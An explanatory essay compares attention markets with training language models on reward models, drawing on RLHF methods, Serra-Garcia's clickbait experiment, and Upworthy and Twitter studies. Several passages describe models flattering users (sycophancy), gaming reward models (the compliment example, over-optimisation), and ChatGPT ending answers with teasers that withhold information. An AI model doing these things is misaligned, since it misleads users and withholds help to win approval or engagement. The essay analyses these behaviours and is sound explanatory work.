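# How training AI on reward models differs from the incentives of attention markets

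## What is being compared?

In an attention market, producers of content compete for people's time, clicks or shares and earn money from them, directly or through advertising. Online news, video channels and much of blogging work this way. A reward model is a computer program that scores text. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit a reward model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then train the language model behind the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

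Attention markets and training on reward models look broadly alike. In both, text receives a signal of approval, and later text changes to get more of it. Publishers who depend on clicks often produce material that draws attention but informs less, and many writers infer that language models will go the same way because their output must also please an audience. The strength of that inference depends on details of both systems that the resemblance obscures, beginning with who pays whom, and for what.

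### One article

Suppose a freelance writer offers an article about a new study of coffee and sleep to a free online newspaper that carries advertising. The editor accepts, and the newspaper pays a flat fee of, say, $300. The writer earns that fee by satisfying the editor, whatever readers do later. But the writer would like another commission, and the editor can see the traffic figures, which may affect that decision. Some outlets (an outlet is a newspaper, site or channel that chooses what to publish and keeps the same name over time) add a bonus that rises with page views. A writer who runs a video channel alone has no editor and receives a share of the advertising money directly.

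The editor is paid a salary to cut the text, pick a photograph and often write the headline, which is the only part most people will see. Some newsrooms briefly show different headlines to different groups of visitors and keep the one that gets the most clicks. A single headline affects what the newspaper earns but not the editor's salary.

Suppose advertisers pay $5 for every thousand times an advert appears, the page holds four adverts, and 50,000 people open the article. The adverts appear 200,000 times and bring in $1,000, before the companies that broker the advertising take their cut. The total is the same if the article gets the study wrong, or if half the visitors leave disappointed after the second paragraph, provided the adverts have loaded.

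Many of those 50,000 people arrive through a platform, meaning a search engine, a social network or a news app. The platform's ranking program orders items for each user, often partly by predicting which ones that user will click, watch or share. The platform usually pays the newspaper nothing for the link, though some video platforms share revenue with uploaders. Its income comes from adverts around the list, so it earns from the time that users spend with the list.

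The reader, at the end of the chain, spends time on the article. Only the reader is in a position to notice whether it taught them anything, and even they may not be able to tell, since a false claim about coffee can read as smoothly as a true one. If readers are disappointed, the newspaper finds out late and only in aggregate, through fewer return visits or, at outlets that charge, cancelled subscriptions. The attention incentive, which is the reward for being clicked, shared or watched regardless of what the reader learns, reaches the newspaper immediately. People along the chain feel this incentive to different degrees. The lone video-maker feels it with every upload, while the freelancer on a flat fee feels it mostly through the editor.

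### One answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether coffee after lunch makes it harder to sleep. The language model can already answer fluently because its developer has trained it on a very large body of text and then on examples of good replies. The developer still wants it to give the better of its many possible answers, but nobody can write a formula for "better". Lambert, who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes the usual solution in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so the developer collects their comparisons of answers.

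The model produces two answers to the coffee question. A rater, a person paid to compare or score answers under written instructions, reads both and picks one. In the interface that Anthropic built for its early work on Claude, the rater held a conversation with the model and marked a preference on an eight-point scale, which did not allow a tie. To train the reward model, Anthropic's researchers kept only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong about caffeine, and the rater may have picked the winner because it was less wrong, clearer or more pleasant to read. Lambert writes that raters give too much weight to an answer's opening words, length and formatting. Raters may also favour an answer that agrees with what the user already believes, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree or flatter even when this makes their answers less accurate.

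Developers also pay for comparisons, mostly by buying them from specialist companies. Lambert's example of a smaller contract is worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks and much of the early batches thrown away. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at between $1 and $10 or more. The developer is paying for a judgement, and the price does not depend on which answer is preferred.

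The next step turns a pile of comparisons into a program that can score answers nobody has compared. Developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a. The Bradley-Terry formula is then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. If a scores one point more than b, a wins about 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting works backwards from the raters' choices. For each recorded pair the developer computes a loss,

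loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the reward model to make the total loss small. A one-point lead for the answer that the rater chose costs 0.31. A one-point lead for the other answer costs 1.31, so the adjustment pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so a score of 4 doesn't by itself show whether an answer is true or even good. It shows how the answer compares with others, according to the raters whose choices produced the scores. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that this one number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the design of the screen. A theorem in economics by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which a single number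 can represent a person's preferences. One condition is that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold for raters, whose preferences shift during the work and depend on how the question is framed.

For this reason Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat the reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2024), more bluntly called the reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to people.

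Once the reward model is fitted, the raters are finished for that round. The developer then trains the language model, which is called the policy at this stage because it can be seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy answers a great many questions, including the one about coffee, and the reward model scores each answer without a person reading it. A training algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

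Left alone, this process can produce answers that score well for bad reasons. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, based on Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the penalty lowers the reward when the policy has become much more likely than the copy to write a given answer. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to answers that open with three compliments, which the frozen copy would almost never write. The policy can still move towards compliments, but the penalty grows as it does and eventually outweighs the extra score. The developer sets the penalty's weight.

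### Checkable answers, rubrics and AI judges

People who compare chatbots with clickbait usually have that pipeline in mind. By 2026 it is one of several sources of reward, and the comparison fits some of the others less well.

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often do without a reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a scoring function takes its place, comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. Whether the code passes doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so the analogy with clicks mostly doesn't apply. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, says that such rewards are much less prone than reward models to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. He also reports that the recipes for two recent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the KL penalty.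 Taste can still play some part, though. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to check an answer does not settle what to reward, and a developer may want to add something for style or length.

Most questions have no answer key. Karpathy asked in the same remark how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke, and since then many researchers have tried rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question. For the coffee question, the criteria might be that the answer says caffeine stays in the body for hours, mentions that people differ, and doesn't invent a study. A second language model, the AI judge, checks the answer against each criterion, and the training program combines the results into one score. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how rubrics were first used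 to test finished models and later to supply the reward in training. Rubric methods skip the Bradley-Terry step because, as *RankBuffer* (2026) notes, they score each answer on its own against its rubric.

AI judges can also replace human raters in picking the better of two answers. Lambert says that this eventually became the default. Cost is an obvious reason, since a comparison by an AI judge costs less than a cent. Leading developers still use human comparisons, however, and regard them as a competitive advantage. How the two are mixed in current models is not public.

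The comparison with clicks still partly applies to AI judges. *RankBuffer* reports that they remain sensitive to an answer's position and length, so a policy may be able to score well for reasons other than substance. But a judge applying a list of explicit criteria is very different from a person scrolling through headlines. The comparison is most direct when human raters choose between whole answers and a reward model generalises from their choices.

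### Matching the parts

| Attention market | Training with a reward model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Policy | A writer earns money and decides what to do about it. The score acts on the policy's parameters directly. |
| Editor | Developer | An editor works with the writers and readers there are. A developer also picks the raters, writes their instructions and decides when training stops. |
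| Click | Score | A click records what a reader did. A score predicts what a rater would have chosen. |
| Reader | Rater, later the user | The person who clicks is the person who reads. A rater judges answers that other people will use. |

The reward model has no row because nothing in a newsroom corresponds to it exactly. An experienced editor has a sense of what readers will click, but the money comes from the clicks, not the editor's guess. The traffic dashboard counts past clicks but doesn't predict future ones. The closest equivalent is the platform's ranking program, which is outside the newsroom. Like the reward model, it is a model fitted to people's past choices, and it determines what gets rewarded.

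That likeness is limited, because readers can ignore an article even after the ranking program puts it in front of a million people. If readers tire of a certain style of headline, clicks fall, the platform refits its program to the new figures, and the style is no longer profitable. Within a single round of training on a fixed reward model, no separate audience provides this kind of correction. The policy receives no approval other than the reward model's score, and a reward model that overrates compliments will overrate them just as much after another million answers. The developer has to correct the error, which it can do by collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's newest answers and fitting the reward model again. Meta did this repeatedly for Llama 2, in 14 stages of data collection by Lambert's count.

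### When a lesson carries over

The comparison is inexact in many places, so a similarity between the two systems proves little by itself. A lesson from attention markets applies to training only if the mechanism behind it also operates in training.

Which lessons carry over to training depends largely on how one describes the mechanism. A description as vague as "people get more of what they reward" fits everything and would make every lesson carry over, while one as narrow as "a newspaper sells advertising space" never fits training and would rule every lesson out. A useful description names the feature whose removal would make the effect go away. One can then check whether training has that feature, lacks it, or has it only if the developer makes certain choices.

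A cookery site that puts an advert after every third paragraph, and earns a little for each advert a visitor scrolls past, makes more money from longer pages, so its recipes soon begin with eight paragraphs about a grandmother's kitchen. Chatbots are also known for wordy answers, but the cause isn't necessarily the same.

The cookery site adds paragraphs because they hold extra adverts. If advertisers paid by the visit instead, the site would lose that reason to include the story about the grandmother. In training on raters' comparisons, the reward model gives one score to the whole answer, so an added paragraph brings no separate reward. The explanation about adverts therefore doesn't apply to AI answers, which do run long, but because raters and AI judges tend to favour longer text and a reward model fitted to their choices reproduces that tendency.

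This difference affects how to get shorter answers. Correcting for length in the comparisons or the scores might help a good deal, and Lambert counts length among the biases that are easier to detect and reduce. Changing what advertisers pay for would have no effect on a reward model. The lesson from the cookery site would apply in full, however, if a developer placed adverts inside answers and rewarded the policy for each one shown.

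## What do attention incentives do to what people write?

A site that earns its money from clicks may inform its readers badly for reasons other than that incentive. Compared with a subscription newspaper, it may also hire different writers, cover different subjects and attract different readers, and any of these differences could explain why its articles are thin. To isolate the effect of the incentive, a researcher has to give similar writers the same material and vary what earns them money.

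*The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026), published in the *American Economic Review*, reports one experiment on writers and several on their readers. It separates three complaints about clickbait that people often treat as one: that it tells readers little, that it misleads them, and that it is false. The evidence is strong that attention incentives make writing less informative, and weaker that they make it misleading. Serra-Garcia found no sign that they led writers to misreport the facts in front of them more often.

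### The writers and their tips

Serra-Garcia, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, hired 149 freelancers on Fiverr, an online marketplace for services. About half advertised social media copy and the rest research summaries. Each freelancer summarised four scientific studies, usually for $20, with a headline and about three sentences per study. This produced 595 summaries rather than 596, because one writer handed in the same text twice.

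The studies came from a set of eight that the *New York Times* had covered in 2019, two each on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. In one, women past menopause who ate a lot of refined carbohydrates were more likely to have insomnia. In another, 18 young adults fell asleep faster on a gently rocking bed. For each study, the writers received the abstract, a plain-language press release and a link to the full paper.

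Every writer heard that the goal was to inform the general public and that the summaries might appear on social media. Each could also earn a $5 tip, on one of three conditions:

- Writers in the information group earned it if a reader of one of their summaries could answer questions about the study correctly.
- Writers in the click group earned it if a reader who saw the summary among several others chose to read more about that study.
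- Writers in the sharing group earned it if a reader thought their summary would be one of those shared most often.

Serra-Garcia varied the instructions along with the tip, asking the information group for informative captions and the other two groups for attention-grabbing, interesting ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the request. The request may have accounted for much of the difference, since $5 that depends on one unknown reader is a small incentive. Ordinary commissions also combine the two, because an editor who needs traffic will usually both ask for it and reward it.

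The writers also delivered all four summaries before any reader saw one, so they could not learn from the results and had to rely on what they already believed about attracting readers. Of the 124 whose profiles mentioned writing work, two-thirds said it had involved attracting attention.

### What the writers left out

Two coders, who did not know which group a summary came from, divided each one into units of information, which were single identifiable statements, often one clause long. They compared each unit with the material the writer had received and classed it as accurate, inaccurate or new. An accurate unit reported something in the material correctly. An inaccurate unit got it wrong or left out something important. A new unit was not in the material.

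One of the studies used Danish records to show that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) is not associated with autism. One writer claimed that the researcher had diagnosed the children, which counted as an inaccurate unit. Another began by reminding readers of rumours about vaccines and autism, which counted as a new unit because the material mentioned no rumours.

| Units per summary | Information group, average | Change in the click group | Change in the sharing group |
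|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.3 | −0.61 | −0.82 |
| Inaccurate | 0.35 | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| New | 0.84 | +0.62 | +0.87 |

The total stayed at about five and a half units. In effect, the click group replaced one accurate unit in seven with something of its own, and the sharing group almost one in five. GPT-3.5, given the same briefs, also dropped accurate units, though its changes were smaller.

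Writers in the two attention groups, click and sharing, more often left out details of how the research was done. In the information group, 48% of summaries mentioned the people, animals or forests studied, against 39% in the click group and 34% in the sharing group. Writers in both attention groups devoted more of their summaries to introducing the topic and addressed the reader directly more often, with phrases like "you will learn how to sleep better". Their summaries were also shorter and easier to read, and about 28% contained an exclamation mark, compared with 5% in the information group.

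Two summaries of the insomnia study show the difference. A writer in the information group chose the headline "Consumption of Refined Carbohydrates Linked to Insomnia in Postmenopausal Women" and reported that the study had followed more than 50,000 participants. A writer in the click group asked, "Could Your Dinner Be Keeping You Awake?", warned that eating too many carbohydrates before bed "may cause insomnia", and recommended a light, protein-based snack. The second summary doesn't mention that the participants were postmenopausal women. The researchers had found a correlation and thought trials were needed before anyone could say that changing one's diet prevents insomnia.

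The coders were supposed to mark a unit as inaccurate if it stated a cause where the study had found only a correlation, so "may cause" is a borderline case. Even so, inaccurate units were rare in all three groups and no more common in the attention groups. Serra-Garcia therefore concludes that attention incentives did not increase factual inaccuracy.

The coders checked the summaries only against the supplied material, so they counted any claim from outside it as new, whether or not it was true. Writers chasing attention added more of these claims. The result shows that they did not misreport the study more often, but it leaves open whether everything they added was true.

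Two research assistants separately checked the summaries for added implications that the material did not support, such as telling readers to change their diet based on a correlation. They found these in 29% of the information group's summaries. The rate was about 12 percentage points higher in the sharing group, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and the click group showed no clear increase.

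### Why leaving things out can win a click

Serra-Garcia's explanation builds on an idea that the economist George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 and later developed into a formal model with Russell Golman. People become curious when they notice an information gap between what they know and what they want to know. A headline can create that gap. Someone scrolling past the insomnia story may never have wondered whether dinner affects their sleep, but the headline raises the question, and they can click to find out. They would have less reason to click if the headline also gave the answer, so a writer who is paid for clicks has an incentive to raise the question without answering it there.

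Writers can also attract clicks by exaggerating. People pay attention to claims that contradict what they expect, so a writer might overstate a finding to make it surprising. Exaggeration should produce more inaccurate units, while opening gaps should produce more introduction and fewer accurate details, without requiring errors. The coders' counts match the pattern expected from opening gaps. Across all the summaries, those with a click rate one point higher also left readers with about 0.3 points less knowledge, as expected if answering the question in the summary reduces the need to click.

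But the information gap probably isn't the whole explanation. If the writers had mainly been withholding the main finding, readers should have lost most on questions about it. In the click group, their score on those questions fell by only 3 points, while their score on questions about who or what the researchers had studied fell by 13. Few people click on a story about insomnia to learn the sample size. This loss better fits a simpler explanation, that writers who want a short, easy summary that speaks to the reader cut the sample and the methods because they are dull.

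The sharing group's results also support this. Those writers could earn their tip without anyone clicking, so they had less reason to hold information back, yet they left out at least as much accurate information as the click group did.

The experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations, and both may be correct. The difference matters in other settings, because withholding an answer helps a writer only where readers have to do something to get the rest, while cutting dull detail can help wherever people reward writing that is easy to read and about them.

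### What readers learned

To test what people learned from the summaries, Serra-Garcia recruited readers in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. In the simplest version, 1,043 people each read eight summaries from one group of writers. With the text still in front of them, they answered 32 multiple-choice questions about the findings, samples, methods and conclusions, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. Readers of the information group's summaries got 57% right. Scores were 5.5 points lower for the click group's summaries and 6.8 points lower for the sharing group's.

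The difference shrank when readers had to answer from memory. The information group's readers got 49% right, and the others were only two or three points behind, a gap that might be due to chance. Readers had forgotten much about samples and methods whichever summary they had seen. Evidently, some of the extra information in the better summaries was the kind people don't retain.

Attention incentives also benefit readers in one way, because more enticing summaries lead more people to read on. Serra-Garcia measured this by showing other participants eight summaries laid out like social media posts, four from the information group and four from one of the attention groups. Participants could ask to read more about as many studies as they liked. They did so for 20% of the informative summaries, 25% of those written for clicks and 24% of those written for sharing. The increase for sharing appeared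 in only one of the two experiments that tested it. Those who read on received the same one or two pages that the writers had worked from. With these pages in front of them, readers who had started from an informative summary got 82% of the questions right.

On these averages, the extra reading only partly makes up for the less informative summaries. Of every 100 people who see an informative summary, 20 read on and score about 82%, while 80 stop there and score 57%, for an average of 62%. Of every 100 who see a summary written for clicks, 25 read on, while 75 stop there and score 51.5%. If those who read on again score 82%, the average is about 59%. Serra-Garcia's own estimate of the overall loss is 2.8 points, about half the loss from the summary alone, and it is only marginally significant. On these averages, the click rate would have to reach about 34% for the extra reading to make up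 the whole loss.

For the sharing group, the extra reading made up for very little, partly because people who read on after those summaries also seem to have learned slightly less from the full material. Overall knowledge was 6.2 points lower, compared with 6.8 points lower from the summary alone. When readers had to rely on memory, the overall loss was about 2.5 points for both groups. Serra-Garcia describes the overall losses as small, which fits the click group better than the sharing group.

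The calculation also depends on what people read after they click. In the experiment, it was always an abstract and a careful press release. On free news sites, the article's writer was often also under pressure to attract attention, so readers may gain less from reading on.

### Readers who never click

Between 75% and 80% of the time, readers did not ask for more and saw only the summary. They knew less, but they might have been aware of that. Serra-Garcia tested whether the less informative summaries also led people to make particular mistakes.

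One test looked at people who had given a wrong answer about a study's sample. Those who had read a summary written for clicks or sharing were about 3 percentage points more likely to have picked a group closer to the general American population than the real sample was. This bias appeared when the summary mentioned the sample. When the summary left it out, people's errors seem to have been more or less random, so a vague description may mislead readers more than no description.

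In a larger test, 501 people read eight summaries, then said whether doctors officially recommend each of five behaviours: sleeping on a rocking bed, eating fewer refined carbohydrates to prevent insomnia, eating vegetables such as broccoli to prevent cancer, taking vitamin A to prevent skin cancer, and giving children the MMR vaccine. Doctors officially recommend only the vaccine. Participants also said whether they would encourage family and friends to do these things and whether they planned to change their own behaviour.

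Even among people who read the information group's summaries, between 50% and 72% wrongly thought that doctors officially recommended each of the other four behaviours. Summaries written for clicks made matters somewhat worse. They clearly raised a combined index of beliefs and intentions, by a third of a standard deviation, although the effect on each component was only marginally significant. Summaries written for sharing also raised the index, but that effect could easily be due to chance.

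The vegetable study used mice and human cells, and the material included a warning that a person would have to eat more than six pounds of these vegetables a day. After reading an informative summary, 62% of readers still believed that doctors recommend the vegetables against cancer. Summaries written for clicks raised that figure by about 15 points.

For this test, Serra-Garcia chose summaries from the attention groups that had scored above the median for clicks or expected sharing, and summaries from the information group that had scored above the median for what readers learned. This probably makes the contrast larger than it would be between average summaries. Because of this selection and the marginal results, the evidence that attention incentives mislead people is considerably weaker than the evidence that they make writing less informative.

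### Headlines on real sites

Hired writers may not behave like publishers, so Serra-Garcia also collected headlines and posts about seven of the eight studies from news sites, blogs and Twitter. At most about 4% were inaccurate, even on Twitter. Serra-Garcia takes their overall similarity to the hired writers' texts as a sign that the experiment was realistic.

About 60% of the news headlines accurately reported something from the study, compared with 65% in the information group and 44% in the two attention groups. The news headlines used question marks, exclamation marks and similar devices about as rarely as the information group's, but were as easy to read as the attention groups'. On most of these measures, news sites wrote more like people paid to inform than like people paid for clicks. We don't know the incentives behind each headline, but they evidently didn't turn ordinary science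 news into clickbait.

Upworthy, a site founded in 2012, shows attention incentives at full strength more clearly. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen groups of visitors and recorded how often each group clicked. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used these records to study which words attract readers. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests covering 53,699 headlines, which visitors had seen more than 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so differences in clicks could not come from the news itself.

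Each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of a headline of average length by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 people who see the headline. The effect is tiny for any single headline, but a site with millions of visitors can profit from it.

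Other differences between headlines matter far more. Upworthy tested four for a story in which a little girl answers questions about cartoon children. All four contained a negative word. In the most successful, which had a click rate of 1.10%, the writer said only that they had known which one she would pick and that it had still "crushed" them. In the least successful, which got 0.66%, the writer said the girl's remarks about the cartoons revealed something "incredibly troubling" about the world. The winning headline doesn't mention cartoons, which suggests that an information gap drew readers, although one example can't prove it.

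Positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's headlines, even though negative words drew more clicks. Stories published later drew fewer clicks, which Robertson and colleagues take to mean that the site's style worked best while the style was new.

The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) reported that visitors had probably not been assigned properly at random in 22% of the archived tests. The seven teams that had published causal research using the archive repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

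The Upworthy records show what visitors clicked on but not what they learned, so they support only part of the argument, that a change in wording can earn more clicks even when the story stays the same. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* provides similar evidence for sharing and argues that the pattern in its title would encourage journalists to write more negatively. That is a prediction about writers, which clicks and shares alone cannot confirm.

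Writers would also find it hard to follow such a reward precisely. Serra-Garcia found that a summary's accuracy, focus and style explained only about 9% of the variation in whether it scored above the median for both clicks and knowledge. Differences between writers explained just 2% of the variation in clicks, so hardly any writer could reliably attract them. As further evidence that attention is hard to predict, Serra-Garcia cites a large analysis of headline experiments by Akshina Banerjee and Oleg Urminsky (2025). An attention incentive therefore leads writers to write what seems likely to attract readers, which can leave readers less informed even when the clicks don't come.

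### Hired writers and harmless subjects

Serra-Garcia is cautious about generalizing the result because the freelancers were not journalists and had no reputation at stake with their readers. A reporter with a byline, or an outlet that wants readers to return, has more to lose from an empty summary. Serra-Garcia calls for research on whether that changes the outcome.

The writers may also have felt less free to distort than someone posting on a personal account, because they knew they were taking part in research and their client wanted to promote scientific findings. Serra-Garcia acknowledges that the measured effect on inaccuracy could therefore be a lower limit. The experiment also covers only the first step from source to reader. People who share a summary often retell it in their own words, and each retelling can leave out more information or introduce new errors.

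For ethical reasons, Serra-Garcia chose studies whose misreporting would do little harm. At worst, a misled reader would probably eat more broccoli or buy a rocking bed. Writers have more reason to provoke when they cover political news, and Serra-Garcia leaves open whether the same incentives would make that news more polarised.

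## What does a paid rater judge that a click does not?

When Serra-Garcia's freelancers wrote for clicks, their tip depended on whether a reader, with only curiosity to go by, asked for more about a study. A request counted the same whether the study mattered to the reader, the headline had stuck in their mind or they were bored. The reader also had to choose before seeing the pages on offer. A paid rater reads the whole answer before choosing and is told by the developer what to value.

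Both differences should make it harder for a text with little substance to be rated well. How much harder depends on what the developer asks raters to judge and how much they can notice in a few minutes.

### The rater's brief

After a developer signs a contract with a company that supplies raters, they agree on written instructions. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes these instructions as intricate and full of priorities and awkward cases, and calls the collection of comparisons one of the most opaque parts of the process.

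The best-known published instructions for raters are those OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters had to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer did what the user meant, in clear language and without rambling. A truthful answer did not mislead, and a truthful summary added no details that were missing from the original text. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. Raters could still favour a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful, unless the user wanted something like medical or legal advice. For close calls, OpenAI suggested that raters consider which answer they would rather get from an assistant trying to help them.

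That order of priorities applied to the final tests of the model. While collecting most of the comparisons for training, OpenAI had asked raters to put helpfulness first, so the reward model was trained mostly on judgments that gave less weight to truth.

The largest of the newer public collections of human comparisons are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. For HelpSteer2, in 2024, raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a long answer could score high on verbosity without scoring any higher on correctness. HelpSteer3-Preference followed in 2025. But as of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released both the full human comparisons and the methods used to collect them. Little is known about what the leading companies now tell their raters.

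Even the 2022 criteria would change how the two insomnia summaries compare. A rater with the press release at hand could mark down "Could Your Dinner Be Keeping You Awake?" for recommending a bedtime snack when the researchers wanted trials before anyone drew conclusions about diet. Someone scrolling past has no reason to check, and their click doesn't show whether they would have minded the discrepancy.

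### Acting on a tweet and wanting to see it

Instructions can only help if people, when asked, prefer something other than what they click on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In April 2023 the platform's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, such as whether a user would retweet it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

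Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking program would have shown each of them. The researchers separately gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then saw both sets in random order, without labels. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

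The ranking program picked tweets that expressed more anger than the most recent tweets did, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the recent tweets typically varied). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The program's picks also showed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about the other side.

Users said they wanted the ranking program's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking program than without it. In politics at least, the program showed people more of the tweets they reacted to, even though they said they wanted those tweets less.

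These results distinguish how people react to tweets from what they say when asked about them. They don't isolate the effect of timing, because people can read a tweet carefully before they reply or retweet. They also show that the two signals often agree. Across all tweets, engagement had a weak positive relationship with what people wanted.

Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by the answers and picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. This selection was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it included fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The selection was less partisan mostly because it included fewer tweets from the other side.

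When asked what they wanted, readers turned down some of the anger that they would have reacted to, which corrected one fault of clicks, but they also turned down disagreement, which may have reinforced another. The researchers could reduce the second problem by adding a rule of their own that, when a user wanted two tweets equally, put the one without hostility towards the other side first. This removed much of the hostile material without narrowing the range of views, which is roughly what a developer hopes to achieve with rater instructions.

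The users are only partly comparable to raters, because they had no instructions and judged tweets for their own enjoyment, whereas a rater judges an answer meant for someone else. The users were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They could choose from only twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement program had already selected. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from political opponents that they would have welcomed.

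### The same two summaries, judged before and after

Serra-Garcia's figures show how timing can affect a comparison between two summaries, one written to inform and one written for clicks, each performing at the average for its group.

| | Written to inform | Written for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who ask for more | 20% | 25% |
| Questions answered correctly from the summary alone | 57% | 51.5% |
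| Questions about who or what the researchers studied | 51% | 38% |

Suppose a developer fitted a reward model to the clicks. Only pairs in which the reader clicks on one summary and not the other would count, because the rest don't show a preference. If the clicks are independent, the summary written for clicks gets the only click in 20% of all pairs (0.25 × 0.80), and the informative one does in 15% (0.20 × 0.75). The first therefore wins 57% of the pairs that count, which gives it a lead of about 0.29 points under the Bradley-Terry formula.

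Now suppose the developer asks people a question about the study after they read each summary, and counts a win when only one summary leads to the right answer. By the same arithmetic, the informative summary wins about 56% of the decisive pairs, a lead of 0.22. On questions about who or what the researchers studied, it wins 63%. The informative summary now gets the higher reward, although neither text has changed.

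People click before reading a text and raters judge it afterward, which explains most of the difference. A headline can attract clicks by raising a question and withholding the answer. A rater has already seen whether the text answers the question, and when raters are instructed to prefer the more informative response, leaving the question unanswered counts against the text.

However, raters don't usually take a quiz, and nobody in the experiment rated the summaries for quality. A rater who saw only the summary written for clicks could not know that every participant was a postmenopausal woman. Showing two answers side by side helps only if one of them contains the missing fact.

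Raters also may not care about the extra information. A rater who finds samples and methods dull may prefer the livelier text even after reading both. When Serra-Garcia's readers answered from memory, the informative summaries' lead over those written for clicks shrank by about half. A lively style may also make a summary harder to understand. In an exploratory analysis, readers did worse on summaries with a more attention-grabbing style even when they could see the text.

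### Teasers at the end of an answer

A chatbot's answer doesn't need a headline, because the user has already asked for it. But the end of one answer can tempt the user to ask for another, as a headline tempts a reader to click. In March 2026, many ChatGPT users noticed answers ending this way.

MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a reply about wolf cuts, a shaggy hairstyle, that ended by mentioning a very specific stylist's mistake that could ruin the cut, without saying what it was. elDiarioAR's *¿ChatGPT te hace clickbait?* gives other examples, including teasers about three cars "even better" for the user's needs, an underrated model among them, and about the one thing doctors never think to check. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?*, a journalist asked about heart-valve surgery. ChatGPT gave a complete answer with useful pictures, then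 said that quite a few celebrities had undergone the operation and offered to list them.

A rater might not object to the offer about celebrities, because it takes nothing away from the answer above it. But someone who asks which car to buy wants the best cars in the answer, and a rater who reads to the end can see that they are missing.

Like a click, the user's next message comes before they have read what the teaser promises. A newspaper has usually written the article by the time an editor chooses the headline, but a language model writes the promised secret only if the user asks for it. One user quoted by elDiarioAR edited and resent the same message several times to learn the "one trick" and got a different trick each time. Other users found that, in long conversations, the teasers offered things they had already discussed.

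A developer who rewarded further messages would bring the incentive to seek clicks back into training. Suppose a complete answer has a reward-model score of 2.0 and leads 30% of users to write again, while a version that withholds one tip scores 1.7 and leads 50% to write again. Training on the score alone favors the complete answer. If the developer adds a bonus for each user who writes again, training favors the incomplete answer once the bonus exceeds 1.5 points, even if the raters judged perfectly. At 1.5 points, the additional 20% of users who write again add an average of 0.3 points, which cancels the complete answer's lead.

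There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a reward for longer conversations. Users mostly blamed the teasers on GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model released on 3 March. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and mentioned user feedback, but that is far from describing such a reward. The company didn't answer a journalist's questions about the teasers.

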